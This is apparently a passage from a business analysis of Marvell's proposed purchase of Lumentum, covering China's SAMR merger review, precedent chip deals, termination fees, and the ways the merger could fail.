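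US authorities have tended to distrust such promises because they are hard to police, but courts can give them weight. When the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying the media company Time Warner, AT&T promised not to withhold Time Warner's channels from rival distributors during price disputes and to accept arbitration. A judge allowed the deal in June 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2019.

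Fair supply is difficult to define during a shortage. If Lumentum can meet only 70% of orders, the simplest rule is to give every customer, including Marvell's own module business, 70% of what it ordered. But customers would then inflate their orders. A rule based on past purchases avoids that problem but penalises fast-growing customers. A monitor would have to choose a rule and revise it as the market changed.

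A strict guarantee would also weaken one reason for the purchase, control over a scarce part. An authority could require Marvell to share that part as if Lumentum were still independent, but Marvell could still design chips and lasers together.

### China's review

China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers mergers anywhere in the world that could restrict competition in China. Under thresholds in force since January 2024, companies must notify the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) of a deal if their combined worldwide sales exceed 12 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) and at least two of them each have sales in China above 800 million yuan (about $115 million). SAMR can also choose to review smaller deals.

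China is among the countries where the deal needs clearance, according to EconoTimes. Chinese officials can order companies that close a merger without approval to undo it, fine them up to 10% of the previous year's sales if it harms competition, and make business in China very difficult, although they cannot cancel a contract between two Delaware companies in a US court. Companies with substantial Chinese sales therefore usually make SAMR's approval a condition of closing.

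#### How exposed the two companies are

Marvell has a lot to lose, because about two-fifths of its fiscal 2025 revenue came from products shipped to China. That figure overstates its dependence on Chinese buyers, since factories there put many of the chips into equipment that American companies use. It is still relevant to the review, because SAMR would want to protect Chinese transceiver makers that buy Marvell's DSPs, even if the finished modules go to American data centres.

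Lumentum's revenue from China is harder to measure because it ships lasers to module makers through several Asian countries. Its total revenue was about $3 billion in fiscal 2026, so it would cross the 800-million-yuan threshold if 4% of that came from China. It very likely crosses it, given how many of its lasers go to Chinese module makers. Its subsidiary Cloud Light is also a Hong Kong company.

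Chinese module makers could not easily replace Marvell's or Lumentum's parts, so SAMR has a reason to avoid an outcome that drives Marvell away from Chinese customers. The Chinese government can also put pressure on the companies outside the merger review, because the world's laser makers need Chinese permits for some of their indium and indium phosphide.

#### How the review works

SAMR's review period starts only when it accepts the companies' filing as complete, which can take weeks or months. SAMR then has 30 days for a first review and 90 more for a detailed one, and can add another 60, for a total of up to 180 days. During this time it consults customers, competitors, trade associations and other ministries. The law lets SAMR consider the deal's effect on China's economic development as well as on competition, so Chinese industry can argue for protection.

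Since 2022 SAMR has also been able to pause its reviews, for example while it waits for information or negotiates remedies, so the 180-day limit is a poor guide to how long a review will take. If SAMR accepted a filing on 1 March 2027 and used all 180 days without a pause, it would have to decide by 28 August. Marvell could then close by the end of 2027, with about four months left for pauses and other delays.

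SAMR rarely bans a merger outright. It more often approves with conditions, and it has done so at least three times in optics:

- In September 2019 it cleared II-VI's purchase of Finisar, a maker of optical components. II-VI had to keep running the two companies' competing lines of optical switches for telecoms networks separately.
- In January 2021 it cleared the network equipment maker Cisco's purchase of Acacia, which makes coherent DSPs and modules. Cisco had to keep supplying Chinese customers with the DSPs on fair terms.
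- In June 2022 it cleared II-VI's purchase of Coherent, the company that Lumentum had tried to buy. II-VI had to keep supplying Chinese customers with certain laser parts on fair terms.

The Acacia and Coherent cases resemble this one more closely, because the buyer either already made parts its competitors needed or was acquiring them. They suggest that SAMR would ask Marvell to guarantee Chinese module makers a supply of DSPs and lasers. Marvell would probably accept that, since it wants to keep those customers.

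If Marvell guarantees laser supplies to Chinese buyers, that promise could later conflict with US export controls, as happened to Nvidia. China's market regulator, SAMR, approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying China. The US government then restricted what Nvidia could sell there. In September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's competition law in connection with the conditions of that approval.

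#### Reviews elsewhere

The joint statement by Marvell and Lumentum mentions regulatory approvals but does not list the countries involved. The European Union and several Asian countries review large technology mergers that affect their markets, and their concerns are mostly the same as those of the US.

Lumentum's laser factory at Caswell may also lead to a national-security review in Britain. Since January 2022, UK law has required buyers to notify the government of takeovers in sensitive technologies, including some advanced materials. The government is unlikely to worry about one US owner replacing another, but it could ask Marvell to keep certain work at the site.

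### Three earlier chip and software deals

The three deals in the table show how much SAMR's decision can matter. It never approved the first two, and each buyer gave up when the contract's deadline arrived.

| Deal | Announced | Price | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP | October 2016 | About $44 billion after the increase | Qualcomm gave up in July 2018 and paid NXP $2 billion | 21 months |
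| Intel and Tower | February 2022 | $5.4 billion | Intel gave up in August 2023 and paid Tower $353 million | 18 months |
| Synopsys and Ansys | January 2024 | About $35 billion | Synopsys completed the purchase in July 2025 | 18 months |

Qualcomm, a US designer of phone chips, had approval from every authority it needed except China's when it abandoned its purchase of NXP. The US and China were by then imposing tariffs on each other's goods, and many observers blamed the trade dispute for China's failure to decide. The deal also raised real competition concerns. Chinese phone makers already depended on Qualcomm's chips and patents, and China had fined the company $975 million in 2015 for abusing its position. Marvell has no comparable history in China and doesn't collect patent fees from the phone industry. But Chinese companies would depend on it for two scarce parts, so they have at least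 as much reason to complain.

The Intel case is more worrying in one respect, because it raised fewer obvious competition problems. Tower, an Israeli company that makes specialised chips for other firms, overlapped little with Intel. SAMR let the deadline pass without giving a public reason. If a small purchase with little overlap can fail, a good competition argument can't guarantee approval for a much larger one. But Marvell and Lumentum might wait longer than Intel, which could do without Tower and chose not to extend the deadline again.

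Tower's shareholders benefited from the failure of Intel's $53-a-share offer. By late 2025 the shares traded at roughly twice that price, as demand grew for Tower's silicon photonics. Lumentum's shareholders may consider this when they compare Marvell's offer with staying independent.

Synopsys's purchase of Ansys is the closest match to Marvell's deal with Lumentum, since both deals join two mostly complementary US companies whose customers also buy from their rivals. Synopsys sells software for designing chips, and Ansys sells software that simulates how products behave. The FTC made the companies sell several overlapping products, including Synopsys's optical design tools. China's regulator, SAMR, approved the deal on 14 July 2025 on condition that the companies honour Chinese customers' contracts, not force customers to buy products together, and keep their software compatible with rivals'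 products.

Politics affected the timing even in Synopsys's case. In late May 2025, the US restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, and SAMR approved the deal less than two weeks later. Synopsys also had an advantage that Marvell lacks, because about half of its payment was cash, which kept its value however long the review took.

These cases suggest that SAMR is more likely to impose conditions on the Lumentum deal than to block it, unless relations between the US and China get much worse. Three deals are too few to estimate that likelihood as a percentage, especially since they were chosen because China held them up. The cases also make Marvell's new target of the end of 2027 look optimistic. Eighteen months from the announcement would be early May 2028, which is within the companies' original target of the first half of 2028.

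### The termination fees and the missing details

If the merger fails, Marvell could owe Lumentum a termination fee of as much as $5.8 billion, or $3.2 billion in some cases, and Lumentum could owe Marvell $2.9 billion. These amounts come from 东方财富网's *迈威尔与Lumentum约定巨额交易终止费 特定情形下双方最高分别支付58亿美元和29亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report published on the day of the announcement, which attributes them to the merger agreement. EconoTimes also reports the $5.8 billion figure.

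东方财富网 reports that only certain kinds of termination trigger the fees, but doesn't list them, and the joint statement doesn't mention the fees. Matching each amount to an event therefore involves some guesswork based on how such contracts usually work, and the agreement filed with the SEC would override these guesses.

The fees were roughly 5%, 2.8% and 2.5% of Lumentum's fully diluted value at the 28 October prices. At early December's price, Marvell's largest fee, $5.8 billion, is nearly 9% of what it would pay for Lumentum. That fee is also more than the $3.9 billion of cash Marvell recently held, so Marvell might have to borrow to pay it. It would be worth about $57 per Lumentum share before tax.

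#### The deadline and the duty to accept remedies

Merger contracts set a final date, after which either side can normally end the agreement if the deal hasn't closed. Many extend that date automatically when only regulatory approvals are missing. Neither the joint statement nor 东方财富网 gives the date for this deal. The companies originally expected to close in the first half of 2028, so the deadline, with any extensions, is probably mid-2028 or later.

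A dispute over the deadline can raise the price of a deal. Cisco agreed in 2019 to buy Acacia for $70 a share, but Acacia's business then improved. In January 2021 Acacia declared the contract over, arguing that China had not approved the deal by the deadline. Cisco challenged this in court, and within a week the companies settled on a new price of $115 a share. If Lumentum's board came to regret the deal, a missed deadline would give it a similar opportunity to renegotiate.

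Contracts also state how far the buyer must go to satisfy regulators. The terms range from requiring the buyer to accept any remedy to letting it refuse to sell a business or change how it operates. Most large deals fall in between and list the remedies the buyer need not accept. The size of the $5.8 billion fee suggests that Marvell's duty has limits, because Lumentum would need less protection if Marvell had promised to accept any remedy.

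The fee encourages Marvell to compromise. If refusing a supply guarantee meant losing the deal and paying $5.8 billion, it would make sense for Marvell to accept one that cost it $2 billion. The incentive weakens if Marvell decides it is overpaying. At the October prices, the premium alone would transfer about $15 billion from Marvell's shareholders to Lumentum's, so unless the merger creates a lot of value, Marvell's shareholders could be better off if the deal failed and the company paid the fee. However, Marvell could not simply let the review fail. Buyers normally promise to make a serious effort to win approval, and Lumentum could sue if Marvell didn't make one.

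### Four ways the deal could fail

The table gives the most likely payment in each case.

| What happens | Probable payment |
|---|---|
| Marvell's shareholders vote no | None, or a smaller sum for costs. $3.2 billion from Marvell if its board had stopped supporting the deal |
| Lumentum's shareholders vote no | None, or a smaller sum for costs. $2.9 billion from Lumentum if its board had stopped supporting the deal |
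| A regulator blocks the deal, or the deadline passes without approval | Up to $5.8 billion from Marvell |
| Lumentum accepts a higher bid | $2.9 billion from Lumentum |

#### Marvell's shareholders vote no

Merger contracts usually let either company end the deal if shareholders vote it down. If Marvell's board had recommended the deal throughout, Marvell would probably owe little or nothing, since a large fee would pressure shareholders to approve a purchase they dislike. The $3.2 billion fee more likely applies if Marvell's directors withdraw their recommendation, or if another company offers to buy Marvell on the condition that it drop Lumentum. It could also apply to a simple no vote, since some contracts require a fee in that case.

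#### Lumentum's shareholders vote no

The same reasoning applies in reverse to Lumentum, whose fee is $2.9 billion. Lumentum could also owe this fee after its shareholders simply voted no, if somebody had made a public offer for the company before the vote and Lumentum agreed to a sale within about a year. Lawyers include such a clause to stop a company from getting its shareholders to reject one buyer and then selling to another without paying the fee.

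Based on the voting rules alone, Lumentum's shareholders seem more likely than Marvell's to reject the deal, because any Lumentum share that isn't voted counts against it. Arbitrageurs' votes partly offset this.

#### A regulator blocks the deal

Failure to get regulatory approval is the most likely reason Marvell would pay the $5.8 billion fee. Qualcomm and Intel both paid fees when China did not approve their deals. Marvell would probably owe the money whether an authority formally banned the merger or just let the deadline pass. It might not owe the fee if Lumentum had caused the delay by breaking its own promises, such as by failing to hand over documents. Contracts may also limit the fee to certain kinds of approval, so a refusal on national-security grounds could be treated differently from one on competition grounds.

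#### A higher bid arrives

Lumentum's board probably cannot look for other buyers, but contracts of this kind let it talk to one that makes a serious unsolicited offer. If the board decides the offer is better, it must tell Marvell, which normally has a few days to improve its terms. Only then can Lumentum accept the new bid and pay the $2.9 billion termination fee. In practice the new buyer bears this cost, because it gets a company with that much less cash. This adds about $28 per share to the cost of a rival bid.

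Lumentum had itself agreed to buy Coherent in 2021, but that March Coherent's board judged a bid from II-VI to be better. Lumentum had until 11:59 pm on 17 March to change its offer or waive its right to match, according to RTTNews' *Lumentum's Board Continues To Recommend Coherent Transaction To Stockholders* (2021). A week later, Coherent ended the contract and owed Lumentum $217.6 million. Lumentum (2021) complained that Coherent's board had chosen II-VI even though Lumentum's last offer, worth $283.12 a share, was higher in total and included more cash.

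A rival cash bid would appeal to many Lumentum shareholders because Marvell's shares have fallen so far. But even at $750 a share, a bidder would need more than $70 billion, and the companies with that much money and a use for lasers, such as Nvidia or Broadcom, would face difficult competition reviews of their own. A rival would also have to bid before Lumentum's shareholders approve the merger, because the board normally loses its right to accept another offer after that, even if competition reviews of the merger go on for another year.

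### Can either side leave because Marvell's shares have fallen?

A fall in share price would almost certainly not let either company leave the deal, since the contract has no price protection. Merger contracts let a company leave if the other suffers a "material adverse effect", a serious and lasting decline in its business. But the definition nearly always excludes a fall in share price by itself. It also excludes general downturns in the market or the industry, unless one company suffers much more than its competitors.

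Delaware's courts also interpret this clause narrowly. They first let a buyer use it to leave a deal in 2018, when the German company Fresenius abandoned its purchase of the drug maker Akorn. Akorn's earnings had collapsed, and the court found widespread failures in its quality controls. Marvell and Lumentum are both growing fast, so neither could make a similar case today.

A board can sometimes withdraw its recommendation after an important event that it could not have foreseen at signing, but contracts commonly exclude share price changes from the events that qualify. If Lumentum's board withdrew its support anyway, it would risk the $2.9 billion fee and a lawsuit. The two boards could agree at any time to change the ratio or cancel the deal.

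Lumentum's shareholders can reject the merger for any reason, including Marvell's share price. Under Delaware law, they must also approve any later cut in the exchange ratio. If they approve the merger in spring 2027 and Marvell's shares then fall, they will no longer be able to vote it down, which would have been their simplest way to stop it.
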